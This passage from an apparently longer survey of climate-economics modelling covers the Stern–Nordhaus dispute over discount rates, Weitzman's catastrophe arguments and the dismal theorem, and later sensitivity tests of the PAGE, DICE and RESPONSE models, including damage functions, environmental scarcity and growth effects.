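Dietz and colleagues replied that Hope had already described PAGE fully in another article, and that they had reported further tests in a postscript and in annexes on their website. This reply is compatible with the complaint, because Hope's article contained the equations and default parameter values, but Stern's team had updated the climate science in the model. An outsider with only the defaults could not have reproduced the $311. To separate the causes of the residual, someone had to add PAGE's other features to DICE one at a time. Economists tried this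 in 2012 with eight runs.

Dietz and colleagues also thought critics were attacking the wrong chapter. They called the aggregate modeling a supplement to the Review's main case, that 1 percent of world output is a reasonable price for avoiding most of the physical risks they had described by region and type of impact. Weitzman found this evasive because, in his view, the Review used a model without committing to it or to any other consistent framework for judging its advice.

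### Right for the wrong reasons?

Nordhaus's published swap proves that Stern's values of ρ and η are enough to produce a price like Stern's in DICE-2007, but it does not rule out other ways of producing such a price. Weitzman accepted that Stern's values were enough and spent most of his article on whether something else could produce a similar price.

To isolate discounting, he left out the climate equations altogether. Suppose that the world can spend 1 percent of output now to prevent damage worth 5 percent of output in a century. The ratio of benefits to costs is

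5 · e^(100(g − r))

With Stern's parameters, g is 1.3 percent and r is 1.4 percent, so the ratio is 4.5 and the spending is clearly worthwhile. Weitzman thought most economists would choose something like ρ = 2 percent, η = 2 and g = 2 percent, which makes r 6 percent and the ratio about one-tenth. Even in this simple formula, changing the parameters reverses the verdict. Weitzman concluded, like Nordhaus, that the Review's strong conclusions come from its low discount rate.

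The same formula also justifies Stern's policy at a discount rate of 6 percent if the spending prevents damage worth more than 55 percent of output. Economists usually assumed damage of 0 to 3 percent for the coming century, but 55 percent would not be absurd for a catastrophe.

Weitzman's first argument for a result closer to Stern's concerned uncertainty about the discount rate itself. Suppose someone thinks 1.4 percent and 6 percent are equally likely to be right. They should average the present values at the two rates, not the rates themselves. A loss of $1,000 in a century is worth about $247 today at the lower rate and $2.50 at the higher one. The average is about $125, which corresponds to a rate of about 2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent if the rates are averaged. Even someone who is 90 percent sure of 6 percent should value the loss at about $27, nearly eleven times its value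 at 6 percent.

This reasoning treats the discount rate as an unknown fact, which works well for uncertainty about future growth or returns. It is less clear that two people who disagree about what people today owe future generations should average their answers in the same way.

Weitzman's second argument was that DICE and PAGE both express damage as a fraction of output, so preventing it pays most when the economy does well, as shares do. On that assumption, the appropriate discount rate is the return on shares, about 7 percent. But he pointed out that much of the harm would fall on farming, coasts and ecosystems, which may be little affected by how fast computers or medicines improve. If climate investments behave half like shares and half like safe government bills, which return about 1 percent, averaging the present values gives a rate of 1.7 percent for a loss a century away. Nordhaus's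 swap could not have revealed the importance of this assumption, because Stern's model made it too.

The third argument, and the one Weitzman cared about most, concerned disasters. From the IPCC's 2007 report he calculated a roughly 3 percent chance that the world would warm by more than 6 °C within a century, and no economist has data on such a world. An extra dollar is worth far more to people whose economy has collapsed than to rich people, so its expected value depends heavily on how likely the worst outcomes are. If economists knew the average and the spread of future growth rates, the probability would fall quickly enough as outcomes got worse to keep this expected value finite. When they have to estimate both from limited data, the probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, and in Weitzman's model the expected value is infinite.

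Nobody can use an infinite value to set a carbon price, and Weitzman admitted that economists had no accepted way of handling such cases. He argued that climate policy may be mainly insurance against catastrophe, which would make the dispute over how to spread consumption between generations secondary.

Hope and Newbery thought PAGE could partly address this concern, since its input distributions can include fat tails if the ranges are wide enough. But the distributions are triangular, so they assign zero probability to anything outside a fixed minimum and maximum, while Weitzman's result depends on never ruling out the extremes.

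Weitzman suspected that the Review's urgency really came from fear of catastrophe, and that its low ρ and η were an indirect way of putting that fear into a standard model. If Weitzman was right, Stern would still have wanted deep cuts even if someone had persuaded him to accept Nordhaus's values for ρ and η. The reply by Dietz and colleagues fits this reading, because they base the case for action on physical risks and treat the model as secondary. Swapping parameters shows what changes a model's output, which may differ from what would change its user's mind.

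Weitzman left it to history to judge whether Stern was right for the right or the wrong reasons. He did not endorse Stern's program. He thought a discount rate of perhaps 2 to 4 percent was defensible. He proposed raising emission cuts steadily over the next decade or two while governments paid for research on early warning signs of disaster and on emergency measures to cool the planet. If the research produced alarming results, he wrote, the world could still decide on all-out cuts ten or twenty years later.

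## Other differences between the two models are measured, 2007–2012

Nordhaus and Hope had shown that the discounting parameters alone could multiply a carbon price by five or more. Over the next five years, several groups tested whether other assumptions could do the same. Some economists thought the answer was already clear. Quiggin (2006) wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* that anyone who varies the Review's parameters soon finds that ρ is the crucial one.

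Stern's team had published tests of its own, but late, in a postscript two months after the Review. Its *Technical Annex to Postscript* accepted that the team's damage estimates were higher than many in the literature. Yohe, Tol and Murphy (2007) report in *On Setting Near-term Climate Policy while the Dust Begins to Settle* that almost nobody noticed the postscript, and that Nordhaus told a meeting at Yale that tests of different discount rates belonged in the Review itself.

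### Best guesses and full risk

Simon Dietz, who had run PAGE for the Review, then tested the model more thoroughly with Hope and Patmore in *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change* (2007). Like the Review, they measured damage as a permanent percentage loss of consumption. They started with the case that included market damage, catastrophes, and harm to health and the environment. It gave a loss of 11.1 percent, slightly above the Review's 10.9 because they drew a new set of 1,000 random futures.

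Raising ρ to 1.5 percent cut the loss to 3.3 percent, as in the team's earlier test. They then put ρ back and changed the treatment of uncertainty. PAGE has 31 uncertain inputs, each with a range and a most likely value. Many earlier studies with other models had simply given every input its most likely value and run the model once. When Dietz and his co-authors did this in PAGE, the loss fell to 3.5 percent, almost as far as it had fallen with the higher ρ. They also tried two methods in between:

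| Treatment of uncertainty | Loss, baseline climate | Loss, stronger climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One run, most likely value of each input | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| One run, average value of each input | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 1,000 runs, welfare of the average consumption | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| 1,000 runs, average of the welfare in each | 11.1% | 14.7% |

The largest step, from most likely to average values, arises because the ranges are lopsided. The exponent in PAGE's damage function, for example, ranges from 1 to 3. Its most likely value is 1.3, but its average is about 1.8, so a modeler who uses the most likely value leaves out most of the bad possibilities. Aversion to risk accounts for only the last step, which is 0.7 percentage points in the baseline climate.

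Dietz and colleagues concluded that the treatment of risk can matter as much as discounting. In their figures for stronger climate feedbacks, the loss is 14.7 percent with ρ at 0.1 percent and full risk analysis, and 1.4 percent with ρ at 1.5 percent and best guesses. The share of this difference due to ρ depends on which of the two is changed first. Raising ρ first lowers the loss to 4.2 percent, so ρ accounts for 79 percent of the difference. Switching to best guesses first lowers the loss to 4.6 percent, so ρ accounts for only 24 percent. The order hardly matters when the changes are measured as ratios. Raising ρ divides the loss by 3.5 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, which is about half of the total change on a logarithmic scale.

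The paper also concedes to Stern's critics that a low ρ is almost always necessary for risk to affect the result much, because most of the risk lies beyond 2100. Someone who insists on a high ρ can therefore usually ignore the argument about risk.

### Why a higher η can raise the loss

The damage function in PAGE has the form

d = β · (T / 2.5)^γ

where β is the share of output lost at 2.5 °C of warming and γ is the damage exponent. Economists broadly agreed on β, but Dietz and colleagues describe γ as "essentially assumed", because few studies looked at warming beyond 4 or 5 °C. If γ is 1, damage doubles between 2.5 and 5 °C. If γ is 3, it rises eightfold. They ran PAGE with fixed values of γ and several values of η, keeping ρ at 0.1 percent and the baseline climate:

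| Damage exponent γ | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 2 | Loss at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% |

At η = 1, raising the exponent γ from 1 to 3 multiplies the loss by six, a larger effect than raising ρ to 1.5 percent. Under the Ramsey rule, a higher η means a higher discount rate in a growing economy, so the loss should fall as η rises. It does in the first two rows, but in the bottom row, where γ is 3, the loss is larger at η = 3 than at η = 1.

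The reason is that η measures how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, and the poor person may live in an unlucky future rather than an earlier year. In these runs, consumption per person grows from about $6,000 in 2001 to $79,000 in 2200 if the climate does no harm. PAGE, as Dietz and colleagues set it up, caps damage at 99 percent of output, so the worst possible run leaves people in 2200 with $790. Setting the value of an extra dollar in 2001 at 1, an extra dollar in 2200 is worth:

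| | Run without damage ($79,000) | Worst possible run ($790) |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.076 | 7.6 |
| η = 3 | 0.0004 | 438 |

Suppose one run in 1,000 is this bad. At η = 1, that run adds about a tenth as much to the average value of a dollar as the other 999 runs combined, and at η = 3 it adds about a thousand times as much. A higher η gives harm less weight when it falls on people richer than those alive today and more weight when it falls on people who are poorer. Which effect is larger depends on whether the model contains any futures in which people end up poorer.

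PAGE produces very few extreme runs. Even with stronger climate feedbacks, consumption in 2200 is still about $41,000 in a run with damage at the 95th percentile. But the few extreme runs are enough to raise the average loss when η is high. With the stronger feedbacks, the average loss falls from 14.7 percent at η = 1 to 7.4 percent at η = 2, then rises to 13.2 percent at η = 3. At η = 3 the 95th percentile is only 5.3 percent, so fewer than one run in twenty must be pulling up the average. The paper also reports the figure for η = 2 as 9.2 percent in a different comparison. It doesn't explain the difference, but an average that depends on a few runs could easily shift this much from one set of random draws to the next.

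The 99 percent cap also affects the results. At η = 3, cutting a person's consumption to a tenth puts their welfare a hundred times further below zero, so a cap of 99.9 percent would have made the worst runs count far more. This is a finite version of the problem that led Weitzman to an infinite value.

Dasgupta's proposal to raise η therefore does not reliably favor modest cuts. Nordhaus's third run, with η at 3 and a carbon price of $36, could not have shown this because DICE modeled a single future. A higher ρ does not always remove the problem either. With ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 3, raising γ from 1 to 3 still increased the loss from 0.4 to 13.1 percent.

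### Vulnerability and the years after 2200

Richard Tol and Gary Yohe, two economists who had worked on climate damage for years, thought that most of the Review's other assumptions erred toward alarm. In *A Review of the Stern Review*, Tol and Yohe (2006) compared Stern's cost per ton with earlier estimates that also used a ρ near zero, and found it somewhat high even among these. They agreed that the discount rate was the main reason for the Review's large figures, but thought there were others.

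Tol and Yohe objected most to the assumption that a given amount of warming does a country the same harm however rich it becomes. The Review's scenarios have African economies growing rapidly, yet its account of the damage includes widespread hunger and deaths from malaria and diarrhea. Middle-income countries can import food and control these diseases cheaply. Tol and Yohe then built a simple model that reproduced a loss of 5.3 percent under the Review's assumptions. In one test, they assumed that poor countries would be as resilient as today's rich countries by the time they were equally productive. Yohe and colleagues report that this change cut the discounted damage by more than half, while raising ρ to 3 percent cut it by about 70 percent, to 1.6 percent.

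The two effects are connected because greater resilience helps mostly in the distant future and would hardly matter at a high discount rate. With a near-zero ρ, future improvements count as heavily as future harm, so an assumption about African public health in 2150 is worth disputing.

The effect of the time horizon depends on ρ in a similar way. In *The Stern Review: A deconstruction*, Yohe and Tol (2007) changed one assumption at a time in their simple model. Changes within reasonable ranges could reduce the damage by as much as 84 percent, while a longer horizon could raise it by 900 percent. In *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review*, Yohe (2006) estimated that 52 to 57 percent of the damage falls after 2200 when ρ is 0.1 percent, and 3 percent or less when ρ is 3 percent.

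His estimate for the low ρ appears too small, because in the Review's baseline case with catastrophes, the years after 2200 account for roughly 4.4 of the 5.0 percentage points.

The Review treated the cost of cutting emissions differently. It stopped counting this cost in 2050, when it estimated the cost at 1 percent of output. Tol and Yohe cited a comparison of other models in which the average cost was 2.2 percent in 2050 and 6.4 percent in 2100. They also accused the Review of counting risk twice. Its figures for catastrophes came from earlier work by Nordhaus and a co-author, who had estimated what people would pay to avoid a disaster, a sum that already includes their dislike of risk. Stern's team treated these figures as uncertain damage and added a second premium for risk.

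When Stern's team replied with further tests, Tol and Yohe took the results as proof that the Review's numbers were fragile. In *A Stern Reply to the Reply to the Review of the Stern Review*, they also noted that the team now gave cost-benefit analysis less weight as a guide to policy. Dietz and colleagues saw much the same sensitivity as a reason to take risk seriously. Both readings are fair, because a result that moves from 3.5 to 11.1 percent depending on how uncertainty is treated is a poor basis for a precise carbon price and also shows that a single best-guess run can be badly misleading. Tol and Yohe still favored starting to cut emissions at once.

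### When nature becomes scarce

DICE and PAGE both measure climate damage as a share of output, as if more phones could make up for less clean water at a fixed rate of exchange. In 2008 Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review*, dropped this assumption and kept Nordhaus's discounting. They took the version of DICE that Nordhaus had used against Stern and replaced its single consumption good with two, ordinary goods C and environmental goods E. With σ for the elasticity of substitution, people's welfare now depended on

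[0.9 · C^(1 − 1/σ) + 0.1 · E^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With these weights, environmental goods initially make up 10 percent of the value of consumption. The elasticity σ describes how easily people replace one kind of good with the other. Sterner and Persson set it at 0.5, so a 1 percent rise in the relative price of environmental goods reduces their use relative to other goods by only 0.5 percent.

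Suppose that ordinary consumption grows by 2 percent a year for a century, to about 7.2 times its starting level, while the environment stays as it is. The relative price of environmental goods rises by a factor of 7.2^(1/σ). At σ = 1 the price rises 7.2-fold, so the value of these goods grows as fast as consumption and their share stays at 10 percent. At σ = 0.5 the price rises about 52-fold, and the share reaches roughly 45 percent. Damage to the environment then costs far more than an estimate based on a fixed share of output. Sterner and Persson give the example of farming, which they put at 24 percent of world output. If half of all harvests failed, the loss would be much greater than 12 percent, because food prices would rise sharply.

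They assumed that harm to the environment was initially as large as the market damage in DICE, which doubled the total at 2.5 °C from 1.05 to 2.10 percent of output, and solved the model three ways:

| Discounting | Environmental prices | Carbon dioxide in 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (ρ from 3%, slowly falling) | fixed | over 600 parts per million | eventually over 3.5 °C |
| Stern (ρ = 0.1%) | fixed | just under 450 | about 2 °C |
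| Nordhaus | rising | about 450 | slightly over 2 °C |

The first and third runs have the same ρ and η and the same initial damage. Changing the form of the welfare function alone moved the best policy from Nordhaus's to one close to Stern's, although the third run cuts emissions less than Stern's at first and more later. Swapping parameters could not have revealed this, because neither side's list of parameters included σ.

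The result depends heavily on σ. With σ at 1, the best policy is again close to Nordhaus's, but with σ at 0.5 and an environmental share of 20 percent, emissions reach zero by 2075. Sterner and Persson admit that σ is hard to estimate well for such broad categories, but they argue that the goods people can least replace will dominate as their share grows. *Beyond the Stern Review* accepts that ρ and η raise real ethical questions, but argues that economists in the debate neglected people's preference for the environment and the chance to revise policy as knowledge improves.

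### Two worldviews in one model

All of these tests changed a few things in one side's model. Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues at CIRED, a French research center for environment and development, instead tried to put both men's beliefs into a third model. In *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* (2012), they used RESPONSE, which has the same basic structure as DICE and PAGE. They found three important disagreements in the two sides' assumptions that they could express in RESPONSE.

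The discount rate on goods was 4.1 percent for Nordhaus and 1.4 percent for Stern, with growth of 1.3 percent in both cases. RESPONSE fixes η at 1, so the group set ρ at 2.8 percent for Nordhaus and 0.1 percent for Stern to reproduce these rates.

Nordhaus and the Review also gave different estimates of abatement costs, the costs of cutting emissions. Both versions start with a backstop price, the price of a technology that could eliminate the last ton of emissions, of $1,200 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2005. Nordhaus expected costs to fall by about 0.25 percent a year, which leaves the backstop at around $1,070 in 2050. The Review put the average cost of a cut at $61 per ton in 2015 and $22 in 2050, even though the cut in 2050 would be ten times as deep. To match these two figures, the group needed costs to fall by 5.22 percent a year, which brings the backstop down to about $120 in 2050.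 They also had to assume that the cheapest ton cost $101 to avoid in 2005, whereas in Nordhaus's version the first ton costs almost nothing.

The last difference was climate sensitivity, which Nordhaus set at 3 °C. The Review's scenario with stronger feedbacks had a range of 2.4 to 5.4 °C, which the group represented by a single value of 4 °C. With the same uncontrolled emissions, damage in 2100 was 2.5 percent of output in Nordhaus's version and almost 4 percent in Stern's.

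Three beliefs with two values each make eight combinations, and Espagne and colleagues ran all of them. Four runs show the effect of discounting, with prices per ton of carbon dioxide:

| Run | Cost of a ton, 2010 | Cost of a ton, 2130 | Emission cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | $5 | $14.50 | 16% in 2010, 25.5% in 2130 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's discounting | $36 | $95 | nearly half in 2130 |
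| Stern with Nordhaus's discounting | $7 | $20 | start around 2050, complete in 2090 |
| Stern | $45 | $103 | start around 2020, complete in 2070 |

The gap between Nordhaus's and Stern's costs in 2010 is $40. Replacing Nordhaus's discounting with Stern's raises Nordhaus's cost by $31, or 78 percent of the gap. The reverse change lowers Stern's cost by $38, or 95 percent. The shares differ because Stern's views on technology and climate sensitivity act more like a multiplier than a fixed sum, adding $2 to a cost of $5 but $9 to a cost of $36. On a logarithmic scale, discounting explains 90 percent of the gap starting from Nordhaus's cost and 85 percent starting from Stern's.

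Even on a logarithmic scale, the contributions of the three disagreements do not simply add up. When the group put both Stern's discounting and his climate sensitivity into Nordhaus's model, the cost of a ton rose above Stern's own figure. Adding Stern's cheap technology lowered it again, because a world that stops emitting warms less and an extra ton then does less harm. The disagreement over technology was therefore narrowing the price gap between the two models, which a comparison of their final prices alone would not show.

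### The crux depends on the question

Emission cuts follow a different pattern from prices. Cuts never exceed 55 percent by 2130 in all four runs with slow technical progress, but reach 100 percent by 2100 in all four with fast progress. These runs suggest that whether the world should stop emitting carbon dioxide this century depends on the pace of technical progress, and that agreeing on a discount rate would not settle the question.

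The abatement equations explain why. In Nordhaus's version, avoiding one more ton costs

backstop price · a³

where a is the fraction of emissions already cut. On the best path this equals the cost of carbon, so in 2010 a cost of $5 and a backstop near $1,185 give a = 0.16. At $36, with Stern's discounting, the same formula gives a = 0.31. The price has risen sevenfold, but the cuts have not even doubled, because each further cut costs so much more than the one before. When the backstop price itself collapses, as it does in Stern's version, even a low carbon price eventually pays for eliminating all emissions.

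The date at which cuts begin also depends on how much the cheapest ton costs to avoid. In the Stern run, that cost is still about $78 in 2010, well above the $45 of harm the ton would do, so the run cuts nothing that year, while the Nordhaus run cuts 16 percent. By 2020 the cost has fallen to about $47, and the Stern run starts cutting. This delay is hard to reconcile with the Review's call for immediate action. It results from the $101 starting cost, which the group inferred from two averages, and from the assumption that technology gets cheaper with time whether or not anyone uses it. If early cuts made later ones cheaper, waiting would be less attractive.

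Changing the discounting in the Stern run makes emissions cuts begin about 30 years later and finish 20 years later, and the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime adds to the warming. Espagne and colleagues say the change does not alter the path "qualitatively", which understates its effect. Discounting is clearly the main determinant of the carbon price in 2010. It has little influence on whether emissions reach zero by 2100, but it strongly affects how much warming happens before then.

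Members of the group later argued from such results that modelers should stop looking for the one right cost of carbon and instead use their models to map a range of costs, based on the different worldviews in the debate (Espagne, Pottier and colleagues, *SCCs and the use of IAMs*, 2018).

### What the eight runs leave out

Setting ρ at 2.8 percent combines two of Nordhaus's parameters into one, so the study can measure the overall effect of discounting but cannot separate the effects of ρ and η. The substitution is also exact only when growth is 1.3 percent. At 2 percent growth, Nordhaus's own parameters give a discount rate of 5.5 percent, while those in RESPONSE give 4.8 percent. Because RESPONSE follows a single future, η does not act as a measure of risk aversion, a role that could reverse its effect in PAGE. The study also reduces the Review's range of climate sensitivities to one number.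 The eight runs therefore could not measure the effect of how risk is treated, which Dietz and colleagues had found about as important as ρ.

The group did not aim to reproduce either man's figures exactly. According to a footnote, the Nordhaus run gives results about half as high as Nordhaus's own. His published $35 per ton of carbon is about $9.50 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with $5 in RESPONSE, a gap about as large as the residual in his 2006 draft. Putting both views into a neutral model removed the differences between DICE and PAGE from the comparison but introduced differences between RESPONSE and each of them.

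To go beyond two worldviews, the group ran all 15,625 combinations of five values for each of six parameters: ρ, growth, climate sensitivity, the damage coefficient, the rate of technical progress and the cost of the first ton. For 13 dates from 2010 to 2130, they fitted linear equations to predict the cost of carbon and the size of the cuts from the six parameters. They then converted the results into elasticities, the percentage change in an output when a parameter rises by 1 percent.

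The elasticity of the cost of carbon was about 1 with respect to climate sensitivity, −0.7 with respect to ρ and only −0.07 with respect to technical progress. Its elasticity with respect to economic growth rose over time and reached 1.4. The influence of ρ and climate sensitivity on emission cuts peaked in 2040, and that of technical progress peaked in 2070. From 2050 on, both technical progress and climate sensitivity mattered more than ρ. The group concluded that ρ is important but does not dominate.

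That conclusion holds for a 1 percent change in each parameter, but Stern and Nordhaus disagreed by much more. Their climate sensitivities differ by a third, which changes the cost of carbon by about a third at an elasticity of 1. Their values of ρ in RESPONSE differ by a factor of 28, which multiplies the cost by six or seven in the eight runs. A parameter's effect on a dispute depends on both how strongly the model responds to it and how far apart the two sides' values are. The regression measures only the model's response, so its ranking does not conflict with the finding that discounting explains most of the gap in price.

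The linear equations were also rough. They explained 54 to 90 percent of the variation, depending on the date and the output, and a few extreme runs distorted them. A more basic limit is that the damage function was quadratic in every run. In later work, Pottier, Espagne and colleagues found that models with a quadratic damage function are insensitive to changes in the rest of their structure. The 15,625 runs varied the numbers widely but kept the model equations the same, so they could not show how a different damage function would change the results.

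## Damage functions, growth and climate equations come under criticism, 2009–2021

In Nordhaus's parameter swaps and the French group's runs, damage grew with the square of temperature, and productivity kept rising whatever happened to the climate. From 2009 on, economists questioned both assumptions. A few years later, some of them worked with climate scientists and found serious faults in the models' climate equations as well.

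### Catastrophes and infinite losses

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, developed his earlier argument about disasters into a formal result, the "dismal theorem". He started with climate sensitivity. On average, 22 published studies gave a 5 percent chance of a value above 7 °C, and he put the chance of a value above 10 °C at roughly 1 percent. But warming also releases carbon dioxide and methane from soils and thawing permafrost. Weitzman added this effect with a standard formula:

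sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − g)

Here 1.2 °C is the warming without any feedbacks, and g is the strength of the feedbacks. By one estimate, the extra gases raise g by 0.067. That increase would raise climate sensitivity from 3.0 to 3.6 °C if g starts at 0.6, but from 10 to 22.6 °C if g starts at 0.88. Weitzman rounded his results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, over about two centuries. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" but argued that nobody could do much better.

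The theorem concerns the value today of an extra dollar two centuries from now. Let Y be the growth of consumption over that time, measured in logarithms. Before any discounting for time, the future dollar is worth e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean m and a known spread s, the average of this value is

exp(−ηm + ½η²s²)

The first term is the growth part of the Ramsey rule. The second makes future dollars more valuable because the future is uncertain. Nobody knows s, and an economist who has to estimate it from limited data should replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Under the normal distribution, the chance of an outcome five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to roughly ten observations, it is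 about 1 in 3,700. The t distribution's probabilities fall too slowly to keep the average value of a future dollar finite, which is the problem Weitzman had raised in 2007.

An infinite average would make ρ irrelevant to the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern. Discounting multiplies the average by some fraction, and the result is infinite whether ρ is 0.1 or 3 percent.

Weitzman got a finite, usable answer by limiting how bad an outcome could be. He set the limit using a value for preventing the end of civilization, similar to the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing one death. The answer depends heavily on this value, which is very large and unknown. He concluded that this kind of uncertainty could easily matter more than discounting.

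### When the theorem fails

Nordhaus objected to the assumptions of the dismal theorem rather than its mathematics. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explained why in more detail.

Nordhaus thought the welfare function gave absurd results when consumption was near zero. If η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A planner would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's own limit does much the same, so the remaining dispute is over how high to set it.

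Nordhaus also looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity, using ice from Vostok in Antarctica that records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, the correlation between the two overstates climate sensitivity, so Nordhaus used it to set an upper bound of around 12 °C. Weitzman had anticipated such an argument and thought a bound would change little, because economists would still not know how much harm such high temperatures would do.

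For his third line of evidence, Nordhaus used data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how quickly economic collapses become rarer as they become larger. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to c^a when c is small, the average value of an extra dollar is finite as long as η is less than a. Most of Nordhaus's estimates of a were around 4, but the estimate from the most extreme collapses was about 2.3, with a wide margin of error.

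Nordhaus took a as 3 and concluded that an infinite result would require an η of at least 4, which he considered unrealistically high. That threshold is correct for average welfare, but it seems to be one too high for the average value of an extra dollar, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem. If a is 2.3, an η of 2.3 is enough to make that value infinite, which is within the range of 2 to 4 that Dasgupta had recommended. The historical comparison is also somewhat biased toward reassurance, because a country in collapse can trade with countries that are doing well and get help from them, while the world as a whole cannot.

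Nordhaus used building rules near an earthquake fault to illustrate how rare events can affect policy. Planners who consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century might ban building within 100 meters of the fault. If the distance soon stops growing as they include rarer earthquakes, rare events matter but the planners can still find a best rule. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters without ever settling, no best rule exists. Nordhaus found no evidence that climate change is like the second case, but he accepted that rare events could still have a large effect on policy.

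Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. If the infinite result is a technicality, his views and Nordhaus's were fairly close. Both thought that catastrophes could matter a great deal, and how much they matter depends on the damage in a very hot world. Nordhaus conceded that few studies had looked at warming above 2.5 °C.

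### Four percent of output at 4 °C

The damage function in DICE gives a precise answer for temperatures that hardly anyone had studied. Its coefficients come mostly from estimates for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming, which cover such things as crop losses and the energy needed for cooling. In the 2010 version, the share of output lost is

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.00284 · T²)

At 4 °C, this function gives a loss of about 4 percent. Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, point out that the function implies the world would have to warm by some 18 °C to lose half its output. They consider this implausible and report that Nordhaus himself regarded the function above 3 °C as a placeholder.

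In 2012 Weitzman proposed adding a term in T^6.754, with a coefficient that makes the loss 50 percent at 6 °C. Dietz and Stern used his function and also tried a larger coefficient, which brings the 50 percent loss down to 4 °C. The Earth has probably not been regularly that warm for at least 10 million years. They argued that losing half of output in such a world was no less plausible than losing 4 percent. The three functions give these losses:

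| Warming | DICE-2010 | Weitzman | Dietz and Stern, high damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.5% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 4 °C | 4.3% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 6 °C | 9.3% | 50% | 94% |

Weitzman's function stays close to the DICE function up to 3 °C, so both are roughly compatible with the same studies. They differ by a factor of five at 6 °C, where there are no data to test them. The high-damage function is a more radical change because it gives more than five times the DICE loss at only 3 °C, so anyone who trusts the published estimates has a reason to reject it. Dietz and Stern did not trust those estimates very much, since no one has observed a world 3 °C warmer.

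### Damage that slows growth

In DICE, climate damage destroys part of a year's output but does not slow productivity growth. Even without emission controls, people in the model are more than 15 times as rich in 2205 as in 2005.

Dietz and Stern thought climate change could also harm the sources of growth. They tested this in two versions of DICE. In one, 30 percent of the damage falls on capital, such as roads and buildings. Firms in this version also learn by investing, so the economy loses knowledge when it loses capital. In the other, 5 percent of the damage falls directly on productivity. The total damage at a given temperature is the same as before, but its effects last longer. Productivity depreciates at 1 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for capital, so productivity losses persist for decades. A productivity loss of 0.1 percent a year would be hard to notice in any single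 year, but after a century it would leave the economy almost 10 percent less productive.

According to the paper's appendix, ρ stayed at 1.5 percent and η at 1.5 in every run, as in standard DICE. The saving rate was a constant 23 percent. These are the resulting carbon prices for 2015, per ton of carbon in 2005 dollars:

| Growth model | DICE damage | Weitzman's damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
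| Standard DICE | $44 | – | – |
| Damage to capital | $76 | $91 | $178 |
| Damage to productivity | $118 | $133 | $233 |

Prices of $44, $118 and $233 per ton of carbon equal about $12, $32 and $63 per ton of carbon dioxide. Including damage to productivity multiplies the price by 2.7 even with the old damage function, and switching to the high-damage function then almost doubles it. Weitzman's function adds only $15, probably because the best policy in these runs keeps warming too low for his extra term to have much effect.

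In standard DICE, the best policy cuts emissions by 16 percent in 2015 and 45 percent in 2105. When the model includes damage to productivity, the cut starts at 27 percent and industrial emissions are eliminated by 2105. When it also assumes high damage, the cut starts at 40 percent and industrial emissions are eliminated by 2075.

Dietz and Stern then replaced the single climate sensitivity of 3 °C with a range of possible values, including a 5 percent chance of more than 5.3 °C. With damage to productivity and the DICE damage function, this lowered the price from $118 to $110, because most of the range lies below 3 °C. With high damage, it raised the price from $233 to $329. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity therefore had a large effect only when very hot outcomes did disproportionate harm. PAGE had given a similar result earlier, when the damage exponent determined how much the worst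 runs mattered.

Nordhaus's 2007 carbon price had risen about tenfold when he adopted Stern's ρ and η. Dietz and Stern raised the price in a later version of DICE fivefold, or sevenfold with uncertain climate sensitivity, without changing either parameter. DICE can therefore produce deep early emissions cuts without a near-zero ρ.

The discount rate on goods, r, can still change when ρ and η are fixed, because the Ramsey rule also includes growth. If consumption per person rises 15-fold in 200 years, growth averages about 1.4 percent a year and r averages 3.5 percent. In the high-damage runs without emission controls, people in 2205 are no richer than people in 2005, or even poorer, so r averages 1.5 percent or less. Because more severe damage also lowers the discount rate, economists cannot completely separate the effect of damage from the effect of discounting by holding ρ and η constant.

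The results depend on numbers with little evidence behind them. Dietz and Stern chose the 5 percent share for productivity themselves and mention another team that tried values from 1 to 100 percent. They did not report runs that combine the steeper damage functions with the standard growth model, so the separate effect of steeper damage is unknown. DICE also has no extra cost for changing the economy quickly, which makes deep early cuts look easier than they would be. Dietz and Stern offered the study as an illustration. It refutes the claim that deep cuts require a near-zero ρ, but it doesn't establish that deep cuts are the best policy.

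### Are the models worth using?

Carbon prices that range from $44 to $329 with the same ρ and η could also be a reason to distrust the models altogether. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that modelers chose the discount rate arbitrarily and invented damage functions without support from theory or data. He also thought the models were no use for assessing the chance of a catastrophe, which he believed mattered most.

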